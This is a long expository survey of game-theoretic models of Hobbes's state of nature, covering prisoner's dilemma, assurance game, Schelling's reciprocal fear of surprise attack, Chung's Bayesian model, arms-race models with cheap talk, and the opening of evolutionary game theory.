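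To see how this could happen, suppose angels keep meeting in pairs, each time with 10 units of water to divide between two causes. Two compromisers take five units each. When an uncompromiser meets a compromiser, the uncompromiser gets all 10. Two uncompromisers argue until the water has evaporated. If nine-tenths of the angels are compromisers, a compromiser gets 4.5 units on average and an uncompromiser gets 9. The uncompromiser does twice as well in any mixture of the two. If angels tend to adopt whichever disposition works better, they will all end up as uncompromisers, and none of their causes will get any water.

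Kavka supposes that an angel's strategy does not affect how many disputes it has or with whom. This is a strong assumption, because compromisers who could choose whom to share a well with would avoid uncompromisers, who would then lose their advantage. Kavka also discusses *avengers*, modelled on Dawkins's "grudgers", who cooperate with strangers but not with those who have cheated them. He accepts that avengers could dominate instead, and that the population might switch between the two states over a very long time, so even on his own model the slide into stubbornness may not be permanent.

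### Why not agree on an arbitrator?

A and B could promise in advance to accept an arbitrator's decision. Kavka replies that angels who rank other values above agreement and promise-keeping will either refuse to promise or break the promise when the decision threatens those values. If B thinks the seedlings matter more than keeping the promise, and the arbitrator gives all the water to the clinic, B has a reason to take some of the water anyway. Kavka says that if someone then forces B to comply, the angels in effect have a government.

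So the arbitration fails because B values the seedlings above a promise, and neither the shortage of water nor the lack of police gives B that preference. Two angels who valued keeping their word most would accept the arbitrator's decision, even with the same water and the same disagreement.

Estlund agrees that moral flawlessness does not by itself settle people's conflicts. But he distinguishes three ways of settling them, and only the first uses sanctions. In the second, people follow a convention as long as most others do. In the third, they are motivated to act as a fair rule would require. If A and B are both motivated to follow the rule that a coin toss decides who gets the water, they don't need an enforcer.

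Bleeding Heart Libertarians also object on moral grounds that Kavka has to suppose perfect people are permitted to fight and have no duty to adopt a peaceful procedure. They argue that such people would normally recognise each other's goodness and so know enough to get past their disagreements. Their exception is a deliberately bizarre case in which a supervillain makes 95% of people believe that everyone else is a mass murderer who must die at once or the world will end. These people would fight without being to blame.

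The objection is persuasive about what morality permits, since it is odd to call people morally perfect if they would rather fight than toss a coin. It is weaker about knowledge, since A may be certain that B is good and still expect B to take the water because B believes it is right to put the seedlings first.

Even then, Kavka has shown only that disputes would persist. An angel who cares only about seedlings still loses if a fight spills the water, so it is puzzling why two such angels would fight when they could bargain.

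### The assumptions behind each argument

In Hume's account, goods are scarce and easy to take, and people have roughly equal power. They favour themselves and those close to them, and they can quarrel without holding false beliefs. They can stop quarrelling by learning from experience that restraint benefits them.

Kant assumes that agents cannot avoid one another and have no public authority over them. He assumes nothing about their information, and his argument in section 44 requires no selfish or hostile preferences. His agents must, however, claim things as their own and reason about right for themselves.

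Kavka's environment has no enforcer, and compromisers and uncompromisers keep meeting in it. His angels have limited information and need not be selfish, but some of them must rank a cause above both agreement and their own promises. They also tend to adopt whatever disposition succeeds. For their disputes to lead to fighting, Kavka would have to add the assumption that they are willing to use force and expect to do better by fighting than by settling.

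## The prisoner's dilemma and its alternatives

Kavka's angels had something to disagree about but no clear reason to fight over it. Many game-theoretic readers of Hobbes supply a reason by assuming how each agent ranks the possible outcomes. Brian Barry in *Political Argument* (1965), David Gauthier in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) and Rawls in *A Theory of Justice* all treated the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Rawls called it the "classical example" of the game. Schaefer and Sohn note that Gauthier compared it to international disarmament, where each country would rather both disarm than neither, but would most like to be the only one still armed.

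### Attack as the dominant choice

In this model, A and B choose at the same time whether to attack or stay peaceful. Each gets 3 for attacking a peaceful partner, 2 if both are peaceful, 1 if both attack, and 0 for being attacked while peaceful. These are the same numbers as in the water game, but here they represent the agents' preferences rather than days of water. Attacking is the dominant strategy, as grabbing was for the selfish agents in the water game, so both attack.

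Piirimäe separates the two preferences that make attacking dominant. The first, that A would rather fight back than be caught unprepared (1 over 0), is fairly easy to accept. The argument depends on the second, that each agent prefers to attack even a partner who is certain to be peaceful (3 over 2). Without it, attacking is no longer dominant.

Hobbes's people probably do not all have this preference. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, objects that they attack because they cannot be sure others will be peaceful, whereas an agent in a prisoner's dilemma would attack even if it knew what the other would do. The model therefore has no place for diffidence, or distrust, which is one of Hobbes's three causes of quarrel.

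### Can scarcity supply the ranking?

An ordinary shortage does not create a prisoner's dilemma by itself. Suppose A and B both want the same 10 units of water, but neither needs them to survive. Each can try to take the water or give it up. Eggers assumes that everyone would most like to take it unopposed, and would next prefer that both leave it alone, since they might still get it later. People differ on whether they would rather fight or let the other have the water. *Dominators*, Kavka's word for those who enjoy conquest, would rather fight, while *moderates* would rather let it go. With the same amount of water, two dominators are in a prisoner's dilemma and fight, a moderate gives up the water to a dominator, and two moderates avoid a fight even if neither gets a drink.

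Now suppose each of them needs all 10 units to reach the next well alive. An agent that gives up the water dies. An agent that tries to take it survives if the other gives up, and has some chance of surviving a fight. Trying to take the water is therefore the dominant strategy for any agent that wants to live, even one with modest desires. Drawing lots would not help much, because the loser would have nothing to lose by fighting.

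In this case scarcity explains nearly all of the conflict, but the result isn't a prisoner's dilemma. If both agents hold back, both die, so peace would not be better for them than conflict. Eggers rules out giving up as psychologically impossible for Hobbes's people, then describes the situation as a zero-sum game in which only one can survive. The claim that no one would give up is modest, but it is still an assumption about preferences, since a parent might leave the water to a child.

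Eggers argues that Hobbes's argument requires such emergencies only in some places and at some times. People who foresee them will try to build up goods and power in advance, even by attacking neighbours who seem peaceful. The resulting insecurity discourages farming, which makes emergencies more common. Rare emergencies could plausibly lead to general war in this way, but only if people have foresight and attacking a neighbour is better insurance than storing water or finding an ally.

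### When the agents meet again

Neighbours usually meet more than once, and A may hold back today if B would retaliate tomorrow. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma over and over with no known last round, and each stays peaceful until the other attacks, then attacks forever. Let *d* be the weight each puts on the next round, so that a payoff of 2 in the next round is worth 2*d* now, and one in the round after that is worth 2*d*². (The sizes of the payoffs now matter as well as their order.)

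Staying peaceful forever is worth 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − *d*). Attacking now brings 3 once and then 1 in every later round, which adds up to 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Peace is at least as good when

*d* ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

With a weight of 0.8, for example, peace is worth 10 and attacking 7. With a weight of 0.2, peace is worth 2.5 and attacking 3.25. The threat to retaliate is credible because an agent that expects the other to keep attacking does best by attacking too. When the weight is below one half, no other threat sustains peace with these payoffs either, so the agents attack in every round.

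The weight that A and B give to the future can be low for reasons unrelated to character. If they have only a 40% chance of meeting again, that weight is at most 0.4, even if they care about the future as much as the present. Drifters would then attack in some situations where neighbours would not. This explanation is structural in a sense, but it still assumes agents who would like to attack a peaceful partner.

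The result also requires that the agents can see who attacked and that there is no known last round. The victim must also survive to retaliate, which may not happen if anyone can kill anyone. If both agents know that they will meet exactly ten times, they have no reason to hold back in the tenth round. Nothing they do in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they attack in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Schaefer and Sohn point out that this argument requires common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on.

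### Why repetition predicts neither war nor peace

Even when the weight is high, attacking in every round remains an equilibrium, since neither agent gains by being peaceful alone. But there are many other equilibria. A and B could take turns attacking each other, averaging 1.5 each. Or B could stay peaceful while A attacks in every third round, so that A averages about 2.33 and B about 1.33. B accepts this if it is patient enough, because permanent war would bring it only 1.

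The *folk theorem* generalises these examples. In this game, any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each agent gets more than 1 can arise in some equilibrium, if the agents are patient enough. A payoff of 1 is the most that either can secure against a partner who always attacks. Schaefer and Sohn conclude that the infinitely repeated game predicts neither war nor peace, so it cannot be used to reconstruct an argument that war is inevitable. To know what A and B will do, we would need to know what they expect of each other, and we cannot infer that from the payoffs.

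The political theorist Michael Taylor used the repeated game in *Anarchy and Cooperation* to argue against the view that rational people need a state because they will not cooperate voluntarily to provide order, as he explains in his later book *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987). Taylor can cite the folk theorem against anyone who says that cooperation without a state is impossible, but the theorem doesn't show that people will cooperate.

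### Kavka, Hampton and short-sighted people

Kavka used the repeated game to bring in reputation. He argued that attacking first is not always rational, because an aggressor risks defensive violence from her victims and marks herself as a dangerous person whom others should eliminate first. This partly answers the worry that dead victims cannot retaliate, since third parties can retaliate instead, provided they hear about the attack and are willing to act.

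Hampton accepted that people in an infinitely repeated dilemma may have good reason to cooperate, and explained war by short-sightedness. In this account, many people do not appreciate the long-term benefits of cooperation, and those who do are afraid of meeting someone who does not. Short-sighted people may care about the future as much as anyone else but mistake a long series of encounters for a single one, or for a series that will soon end. Because this is an error of reasoning, the derivation no longer rests on structure alone, and it would not explain war among agents who understand their situation and know that others do too.

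Schaefer and Sohn object that on this account violence breaks out only when somebody foolish is involved, which Hobbes never says. In *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (2009), the political philosopher Michael Moehler grants that some people may misconceive their situation, but argues that the far-sighted ones are not in a prisoner's dilemma, repeated or not. They would be peaceful if they could be sure that others would be.

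### Peaceful preferences and the assurance game

In an *assurance game*, each agent likes mutual peace best. A simple version gives each agent 3 for mutual peace, 2 for attacking a peaceful partner, 1 for mutual attack and 0 for being attacked while peaceful. This is the prisoner's dilemma with the top two payoffs swapped.

Suppose A thinks that B will be peaceful with probability *p*. Staying peaceful is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and attacking is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Staying peaceful is better when *p* is above 1/2. The game has two equilibria, peace and war, as did the water game between agents who disliked gaining at another's expense. Moehler's own payoffs are 4, 3, 0 and −2, which make being attacked while peaceful much worse, so A must be more than two-thirds sure that B will be peaceful before staying peaceful. The environment can thus affect how much trust peace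 requires, by making a surprise attack more or less damaging, but it doesn't determine how much trust there is.

Gabriella Slomp and Manfredi La Manna proposed another alternative, the game of *chicken*, in which each agent would rather submit than fight. The table shows A's payoffs in all three games.

| | A attacks, B peaceful | Both peaceful | Both attack | A peaceful, B attacks | Equilibria without randomising |
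|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both attack |
| Assurance game | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both peaceful, or both attack |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | One attacks and the other submits |

Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each agent chooses at random whether to attack. With these numbers, each attacks with probability one half, so they fight a quarter of the time. Eggers rejects Chicken as a model of Hobbes because a person who expected an attack would do better not to strike first. That is a good objection to using Chicken to interpret Hobbes, but some agents may well prefer submission to war.

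Moehler supports the assurance game by citing *Leviathan*, where Hobbes separates the law of nature that requires people to lay down their right to everything, if others are willing to do the same, from the law that requires them to keep their agreements. Moehler takes the first law to be about assurance and thinks the problem of keeping agreements arises only once society exists. Schaefer and Sohn reply that this reading leaves out the aggressive people whom Hobbes plainly puts in the state of nature. They add that the game doesn't explain why war is inevitable, since peace is also an equilibrium, which A and B could reach by talking or by moving one after the other.

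The claim that moving in turn helps is correct, because if A visibly stays peaceful first, B does best to follow. Talk is less reliable because even an agent that plans to attack does better if its partner is peaceful (a payoff of 2 rather than 1), so it too would promise peace.

Eggers tries to save the derivation of war by assuming that Hobbes's people follow a *maximin* rule, choosing the action with the best worst case. The worst result of attacking is 1 and the worst result of staying peaceful is 0, so they attack. But the rule ignores probabilities. If A were 99% sure that B was peaceful, A would still attack, even though attacking would yield 1.99 on average and staying peaceful would yield 2.97. The fear of violent death that Hobbes describes makes this caution understandable, but the rule is still an assumption about how people reason. Eggers concedes that we can't tell whether attacking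 is rational without probabilities and payoffs that Hobbes doesn't give.

Eggers concludes that no single game represents Hobbes's state of nature. When the question is whether to strike first, two dominators are in a prisoner's dilemma and two moderates are in an assurance game. A moderate and a dominator play what the philosophers Graham Dodds and David Shoemaker call an *assurance dilemma*. The dominator attacks whatever the moderate does, so the moderate attacks too. The competition for vital goods is another game, and it explains why people distrust each other to begin with. This seems the best account of Hobbes's text, but it makes the outcome depend on whether the people who meet are moderates or dominators, as well as on which goods are scarce.

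### More than two agents

Hobbes wrote of a war of all against all, but these models have only two players. In *On Hobbes's state of nature and game theory*, the economist Bertrand Crettez (2017) defines a state of nature for any number of players. It is a set of choices in which the others' choices are the worst possible for each agent, given what that agent does. Mutual attack fits this definition in all three games in the table.

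Crettez calls a state of nature *rational* if it is also a Nash equilibrium, and proves that each agent then gets its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. An agent can't get more than this because the others are already doing their worst against its choice, and if it got less, it would switch to the choice that guarantees more. Mutual attack is rational in the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, where it gives each agent its maximin payoff of 1. It is not rational in chicken, because each agent gets 0 when both attack but could guarantee itself 1 by submitting.

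The theorem describes how badly off agents are in such a war, but it doesn't prove that they will end up in one. The assurance game has an equilibrium of peace as well as one of war. Having more agents doesn't always make war more stable either. Crettez gives an example in which the state of nature stops being an equilibrium once the number of agents passes a tipping point.

### What people do in laboratory dilemmas

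Some people cooperate when they play a prisoner's dilemma for money, once and with a stranger, though all of them would defect (the laboratory equivalent of attacking) if material payoffs determined their preferences. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 37 studies, Sally found that people cooperated 47.4% of the time on average, with rates from 5% to 96.9%.

*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports newer experiments with eight versions of the game. In one version, a player earned 600 units of experimental money for defecting against a cooperator, 500 for mutual cooperation, 200 for mutual defection and 20 for cooperating with a defector. The options had neutral labels, and participants had to answer questions about the payoffs before choosing. When participants played all eight games without learning the results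 in between, students cooperated in 28% to 49% of cases and online workers in 40% to 60%, depending on the game. In a separate experiment, about 1,600 online workers played one game each, and 47% to 64% cooperated.

The size of the payoffs also affected how often people cooperated, which it would not have done if everyone had maximised their own money. Cooperation was more common when there was more to gain from it. In the experiment where each person played one game, the cooperation rate averaged about 59% in the games where mutual defection paid 200 and about 52% in those where it paid 400.

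Researchers disagree about how much cooperation depends on risk, meaning how much a player stands to lose by cooperating with a defector. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, analysed 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that differences in cooperation between one-shot games depended mainly on risk. The extra gain from exploiting a cooperator explained more in games with a fixed number of rounds. Gächter and colleagues found no significant effect of risk in their own experiments. They also found none when they reanalysed the 36 of Mengel's 73 one-shot games that met the standard conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, although the smaller sample makes this result harder to interpret.

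Gächter and colleagues suggest that many people dislike unequal results or want the pair to earn as much as possible. For such people, a game with the monetary payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma may be an assurance game. In line with this, participants who thought their partner was likely to cooperate were more likely to cooperate themselves. But preferences can't be inferred unambiguously from choices. Gächter and colleagues also mention *magical thinking*, a peculiarity of reasoning in which a person believes that cooperating makes the partner more likely to cooperate. Even an entirely selfish person could cooperate for this reason.

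The participants were playing for a few dollars and faced no danger, so we can't infer from these rates how many people would hold back at a well in the desert. But the rates do show that a table of material results isn't enough to establish a prisoner's dilemma. They aren't especially reassuring about peace, either, because an agent with Moehler's payoffs needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its partner will cooperate, and the cooperation rate wasn't that high in any of the eight games.

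### The assumptions in each model

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, agents meet once, cannot make binding agreements and can gain materially by attacking. They need no information about each other and hardly any reasoning. The argument depends mainly on their preferences, since each must want to attack even a peaceful partner.

In the repeated game, the agents still have that preference, but they will probably meet again, and they see who attacked, survive to retaliate and think about later rounds. War follows only if they put little weight on the future, misunderstand their situation or already expect war.

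In the assurance game, the agents prefer peace and fight only if they doubt each other enough, or reason so cautiously that any doubt leads them to fight. Eggers's contest over vital goods assumes the least about the agents, who need only want to live and see that giving up means death, but the most about the environment, which must have too little for both to survive.

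## How peaceful agents can come to fight out of fear

The assurance game does not explain why the agents doubt each other. Several economists and philosophers have tried to explain this, and to find out whether the doubt can grow until war is certain. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, call the problem the *Hobbesian trap*. Agents attack because they fear the other side will strike first, even though they would be content to keep what they have.

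### Schelling's burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational agents could reason their way into a fight that neither wants. In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to shoot, the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to expect this, and so on. It seems that a small suspicion should grow with every step.

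To test this, Schelling gave each agent 1 for mutual peace, *h* for surprising the other, −*h* for being surprised and 0 if both attack, with *h* less than 1. He also gave each agent some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps through madness or an accident, and assumed that both agents know these chances. Let *h* be 0.5. If B's chance is 20%, A gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average by waiting and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 by attacking, so A waits. If B's chance is 80%, A gets −0.2 by waiting and 0.1 by attacking, so A attacks. A does better by attacking once B's chance exceeds 1 − *h*, which is 50% here.

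Schelling found that the likelihood of an attack either stays where it started or jumps to certainty, rather than rising step by step as the agents' fears compound. If both chances are below 50%, neither agent has a reason to attack, and since both can see this, neither has anything more to fear. If either chance is above 50%, one agent attacks in self-defence and the other, expecting this, attacks too.

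This result depends on an assumption about reasoning. Schelling's agents choose peace whenever both can see that mutual peace is the best outcome for each. This assumption rules out mutual attack, the other equilibrium of the assurance game.

Schelling described two ways that fear of attack can build on itself. If people shoot from nervousness rather than calculation, each one's nervousness makes the other more nervous and more likely to shoot. That is psychology in the narrow sense, but a warning system can have the same effect without any emotion. A country that wants to avoid missing a real attack will tell its radar operators to act on weaker evidence, which makes them more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and start a war by accident. The other country then faces a greater risk of attack and lowers its own standard of evidence. Depending on the numbers, the risk of war may settle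 at a higher level or keep rising.

One of Schelling's remedies is for a country to pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business together.

### A few conquerors among people who want peace

The philosopher Hun Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, replaced Schelling's accidents with people who love conquest. His model is a *Bayesian game*, in which each agent knows how common each type is but not which type it has met. A share *q* of the population are dominators, who attack whatever they expect the other agent to do, and the rest are moderates. A moderate values survival at *l* and gets an extra *p* if both sides are peaceful. If only one agent attacks, the other dies, and if both attack,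 each has an even chance of surviving.

| A moderate's payoff | Partner is peaceful | Partner attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | *l* + *p* | 0 |
| Attack | *l* | *l*/2 |

Suppose a moderate makes the most hopeful assumption possible, which is that every other moderate will be peaceful. Staying peaceful is then worth (1 − *q*)(*l* + *p*) on average. Attacking is worth (1 − *q*)*l* + *ql*/2. Attacking is better when *ql*/2 is greater than (1 − *q*)*p*, or

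*l* > 2*p*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

When *p* is 1 and a tenth of the population are dominators, moderates are certain to attack if they value survival at more than 18. If one person in a hundred is a dominator, this threshold rises to 198. Above the threshold, a moderate attacks even if it trusts every other moderate completely, so it doesn't have to consider anyone else's fear. Below it, both peace and war among the moderates are possible, as in the assurance game.

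Chung argues that the primary cause of conflict in Hobbes is uncertainty, and that other game-theoretic models wrongly rely on people's egoism. His moderates prefer peace, and they can make up most of the population. The calculation works even if the dominators don't enjoy conquest. Starving people or malfunctioning machines that attacked everyone they met would have the same effect on the moderates.

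Still, the model depends on how much the moderates value survival compared with peace. The bonus *p* has to include every reason for leaving a peaceful neighbour alone, including trade and conscience. For someone who would be tormented by having killed an innocent person, *p* might be 10 rather than 1, and the threshold when a tenth of the population are dominators would rise from 18 to 180. So Chung doesn't need to assume that everyone is an egoist, but he still needs assumptions about what people care about.

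Schaefer and Sohn similarly object that war is certain however few dominators there are only if people put an unlimited value on their own lives. Chung supports a high value by quoting Hobbes's remark that self-preservation is each person's greatest good, but Schaefer and Sohn reply that Hobbes says in the same work that pain can lead people to count death as a good. They add that anyone who valued his life without limit would refuse to take even a slight risk to help someone else, so the argument would again assume egoism. This is a good objection to the claim that war is certain however few dominators there are. It is weaker when dominators are fairly common, since a parent could value survival at 18 times the bonus from peace and still risk their life for a child.

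### Trust that unravels

Chung's moderates all have the same breaking point, but the agents in Schaefer and Sohn's model differ in how much they dislike inequality, which allows distrust to spread.

The agents play the water game, in which each gets 2 if both show restraint and 1 if both grab. If only one grabs, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent's utility is its own amount minus *a* times the difference between the two amounts. An agent with a positive *a* values grabbing alone at 3 − 3*a* and showing restraint while the other grabs at −3*a*. Dominators have a negative *a* because they enjoy being ahead.

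If the other agent holds back with probability *x*, holding back is worth 2*x* − 3*a*(1 − *x*) and grabbing is worth (3 − 3*a*)*x* + (1 − *x*). Holding back is at least as good when

*x* ≥ 1/2 + 1/(6*a*).

An agent whose *a* is 1 needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will hold back before it holds back itself. If its *a* is 1/3, it needs to be certain, and if its *a* is below 1/3, it grabs no matter what it expects the other to do.

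Suppose that the values of *a* are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 and that everyone knows this, but nobody can see anyone else's value. There are no dominators. Agents with *a* below 1/3, a sixth of the population, will grab, so at most 83% can hold back. Agents with *a* below 0.5 hold back only if more than 83% of agents do, so they grab too, leaving at most 62.5%. Even the most equality-minded agents need two-thirds to hold back, so everyone grabs.

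The agents do all of this reasoning before they meet. It requires common knowledge of rationality, and the chain of reasoning gets longer when fewer agents grab unconditionally. If the range starts at 0.323 instead of 0.2, only about 1.5% of agents always grab. The formula still predicts that everyone will grab, but only after ten rounds of reasoning rather than three. Some agents would have to rely on what others think that others think, many levels deep, and it is hard to believe that people do this.

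Schaefer and Sohn prove that when the range ends at 1, any share of unconditional grabbers, however small, destroys cooperation. They acknowledge that some cooperation can survive with other distributions, and say their result roughly requires the population to be "not too altruistic".

Cooperation survives in a population where the values of *a* run evenly from 0.2 to 5. About 97.2% of agents are then above 1/3. At that level of cooperation, agents below about 0.353 stop holding back, which leaves 96.8%, and the next round leaves 96.7%. The process stops there, with about 97% of agents holding back. Schaefer and Sohn do not give this calculation, which is worked here from their formula. The share of agents who always grab is 2.8%, nearly twice the 1.5% that was enough to end cooperation in the other population.

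Cooperation can survive even if no agent has a value above 1. Such values may seem strange, since an agent with one would rather pour away some of its own water than stay ahead. For example, suppose 5% of agents have a value of 0.2 and the rest are between 0.8 and 1. The most suspicious of the 95% needs a probability of about 0.71 that the other agent will hold back, so all of them can hold back. Cooperation unravels only if, each time some agents lose trust, enough others are near their own breaking points to lose it next. Nothing about the water or the lack of police guarantees that agents' preferences will be spread out in this way.

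Schaefer and Sohn also anticipate the objection that they removed the dominators only by redefining them. Chung counts anyone who would attack a peaceful partner as a dominator, whereas they count only people who enjoy being ahead. They reply that earlier models cannot distinguish people who enjoy conquest from people who only want the gains. The distinction is useful because it shows that war in their model does not depend on a desire for glory. But they concede that it still depends on some agents who would take from a peaceful partner, since everyone could hold back if there were none.

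### Learning from bad encounters

In *War or peace?*, the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf (2006) objects that once a population contains different types of people, deductive models of this kind have to assume that everyone knows an unrealistic amount about their shared situation. In his own model, the agents have no common knowledge. They meet repeatedly and change their behaviour as they learn from experience what benefits them. Payoffs differ among moderates, so some tolerate more aggression than others before they start attacking too.

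Vanderschraaf ran computer simulations of the model, and the populations ended up at peace or at war depending on the initial conditions. A small percentage of dominators could be enough to cause war. The least tolerant moderates start attacking after a few bad encounters, which gives the others more bad encounters, until nearly everyone is copying the dominators. Vanderschraaf quotes Hume, who says that other people's injustice gives him a new reason for his own, since he would be a dupe if he alone held back.

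Vanderschraaf found that without dominators, peace was stable for a wide range of settings. Schaefer and Sohn mention, however, that war can also break out if moderates often attack by accident. A high rate of accidents therefore has much the same effect as in Schelling's model.

Schaefer and Sohn criticise the simulations for showing only what tends to happen, whereas Hobbes wanted to deduce war like a theorem in geometry. They also think that Vanderschraaf's simple learning rule may be as unrealistic as perfect rationality. The point about geometry matters for interpreting Hobbes, but it is not a reason to doubt Vanderschraaf's prediction. For predicting what real agents would do, a model in which they learn from being attacked seems more plausible than one in which they need ten rounds of reasoning about other minds. But agents can learn from an attack only if they survive it or hear about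 it, and in Chung's model the peaceful agents who are attacked die.

### Arms races and cheap talk

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found a similar spread of distrust between two governments deciding whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds pays a cost *c*, which the other cannot observe, and gains a small amount *μ* if the other does not build. A government that does not build loses *d* if the other does. Because *d* is more than the highest possible cost, building is always the best response to a rival that builds. Only a government whose cost is below *μ* wants to build when its rival does not.

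Suppose that *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.1, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Then 1.25% of governments would build whatever the other government did. That 1.25% risk of losing 10 is enough to make governments with costs up to about 0.22 build as well, which raises the share to 2.8%. At that higher risk, governments with costs up to 0.38 also build, and the share rises to 4.7%, then 7.1%, then 10%, and eventually 100%. Two governments will therefore build for certain even if both have high costs and would much prefer not to.

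Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever the costs satisfy their *multiplier condition*. For every possible cost *c*, the share of governments with costs no higher than *c* must be at least *c*/*d*. Evenly spread costs always meet this condition. If nearly all costs were between 4 and 8, a small risk would tempt hardly any government and the process would stop almost immediately. Here too, the result depends on how the agents' private characteristics are distributed. The result also requires doubt on both sides, because the distrust cannot spread if everyone knows one government's cost.

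In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments arm even though they fully understand the spiral they are in, whereas the political scientist Robert Jervis had argued that arms races of this kind happen partly because governments do not understand it. The result is useful for the structural view because it means an arms race need not involve a mistake.

The governments may be able to avoid the race by talking first. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and does not bind the sender. As in the assurance game, even a government that plans to arm has a reason to sound peaceful. But Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talk works. Governments with the lowest costs, whom they call very tough, announce that they are doves. So do the normal governments, which have high costs. The fairly tough ones in between announce that they are hawks. What happens next depends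 on the two messages:

- If both say they are hawks, neither builds. Each has revealed that it is not one of the governments that build regardless.
- If one says hawk and the other says dove, both build.
- If both say they are doves, the normal governments do not build and the very tough ones do.

No government gains by sending a different message. A normal government would get into more arms races if it claimed to be a hawk. A very tough one does best by posing as a dove and arming against rivals that trust it. A fairly tough government mainly wants to match its rival's choice, so it announces that it is a hawk to make sure it will know what that choice will be.

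The talk works because it breaks the chain of distrust. With the same numbers as before, Baliga and Sjöström's conditions class governments with costs below about 1.2 as very tough, those with costs above about 1.72 as normal, and those in between as fairly tough. After two dovish messages, there is a 16% chance that the other government is very tough. That risk is enough to make a government build if its cost is below about 1.68. The fairly tough governments have already identified themselves, and the normal ones all have costs above 1.68, so they don't build.

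In this example, neither government builds about 62% of the time and both build about 15% of the time. In the remaining cases, a very tough government arms alone against a normal one that believed it. Baliga and Sjöström mention Hitler as a real example of this kind of false dove, because he signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. If the gain from arming alone falls from 0.1 to 0.001, so that governments that always build are extremely rare, neither side builds about 95% of the time and both build about 1% of the time.

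The governments can also ignore each other's messages, in which case the arms race is as certain as before. So talk makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. Baliga and Sjöström add that it would not help against Schelling's faulty warning systems, where the trouble isn't uncertainty about what the other side wants. It would not help either if the advantage of striking first were so large that most governments would attack a peaceful rival, since they would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. (Signals that are costly to send raise other questions, which belong with the theory of war between states.)

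### Defence, flight and recognising peaceful agents

In the models of war, peaceful agents attack out of fear only if attacking is safer than waiting. Chung's moderates have an even chance of surviving if both sides attack and no chance if they are attacked while peaceful. If walls or guards raised that second chance to 40%, the value of survival at which moderates are certain to attack would rise from 18 to 90, with a tenth of the population dominators and *p* at 1. If being attacked while peaceful were no worse than a mutual attack, no value would be high enough, because an agent would gain nothing by attacking first.

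Chung's agents cannot leave, either. If they could walk away and be sure of surviving, moderates would do better to leave than to attack, since leaving would bring *l* and attacking brings only 0.95*l* when a tenth of the population are dominators. Nothing in Chung's payoffs is explicitly scarce, but scarcity can make leaving unsafe. If the only water for miles is in the pool between A and B, walking away may be as deadly as staying.

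The agents must also be unable to tell who is peaceful. In Schaefer and Sohn's population with values from 0.2 to 1, about 69% of pairs could cooperate if each agent could see the other's value, but none can when the values are hidden. Baliga and Sjöström's later survey discusses the outbreak of the First World War, which many writers explain by each power's fear that waiting would let its enemy strike the decisive blow. The historian Fritz Fischer argued instead that Germany wanted territory and commercial expansion. Historians still disagree about Germany's motives, so it isn't surprising that other governments could not be sure of them in 1914.

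### What the fear models assume

The models of war assume that there is no enforcer, that striking first is an advantage, and that agents cannot simply leave or defend themselves well enough. The arms race model likewise assumes that a side does very badly if it alone is unarmed. The agents cannot see each other's preferences. Schelling, Chung, Schaefer and Sohn, and Baliga and Sjöström also assume that the agents know how common dangerous agents are, while Vanderschraaf's agents learn this from experience.

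Most of the agents can prefer peace, but peaceful preferences alone don't make war certain in any of these papers. In almost every case, war also requires some agents who would attack a peaceful partner, or enough accidents to have the same effect. The others must care enough about survival, or about not being exploited, for a small risk to outweigh the benefits of peace. When distrust spreads from one agent to the next, their preferences must also vary in a way that keeps it spreading.

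The models require very different levels of reasoning from their agents. Chung's moderates only have to compare two averages once the threshold is passed, and Vanderschraaf's agents learn from their own encounters. Schaefer and Sohn's agents, like Baliga and Sjöström's governments, have to predict what others will do, knowing that the others are doing the same.

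## Animals and microbes that fight without human motives

The agents in the fear models have preferences and act on them, even those in Vanderschraaf's model, which only learn from experience. But spiders, wasps and even bacteria, which have no brains, also fight over scarce resources. In evolutionary game theory, "natural selection replaces reason", as the biologist Maynard Smith (1989) writes in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, so the theory explains their fighting with the same kind of payoff table without assuming that any of them thinks about it.

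### How selection replaces choice

In this theory, a *strategy* is an inherited rule of behaviour, such as "fight until injured". Its *payoff* is the change it makes to an animal's expected number of offspring. Animals whose rule has a higher payoff leave more offspring, who inherit the rule, so it becomes more common. The animals don't have to want offspring or understand what they are doing.

Schaefer and Sohn object that material results are confused with preferences in models of Hobbes. This objection does not apply to animal populations, where only the effect on the number of offspring determines which behavioral rules spread. If we know that effect for every outcome, we know the game's payoffs.

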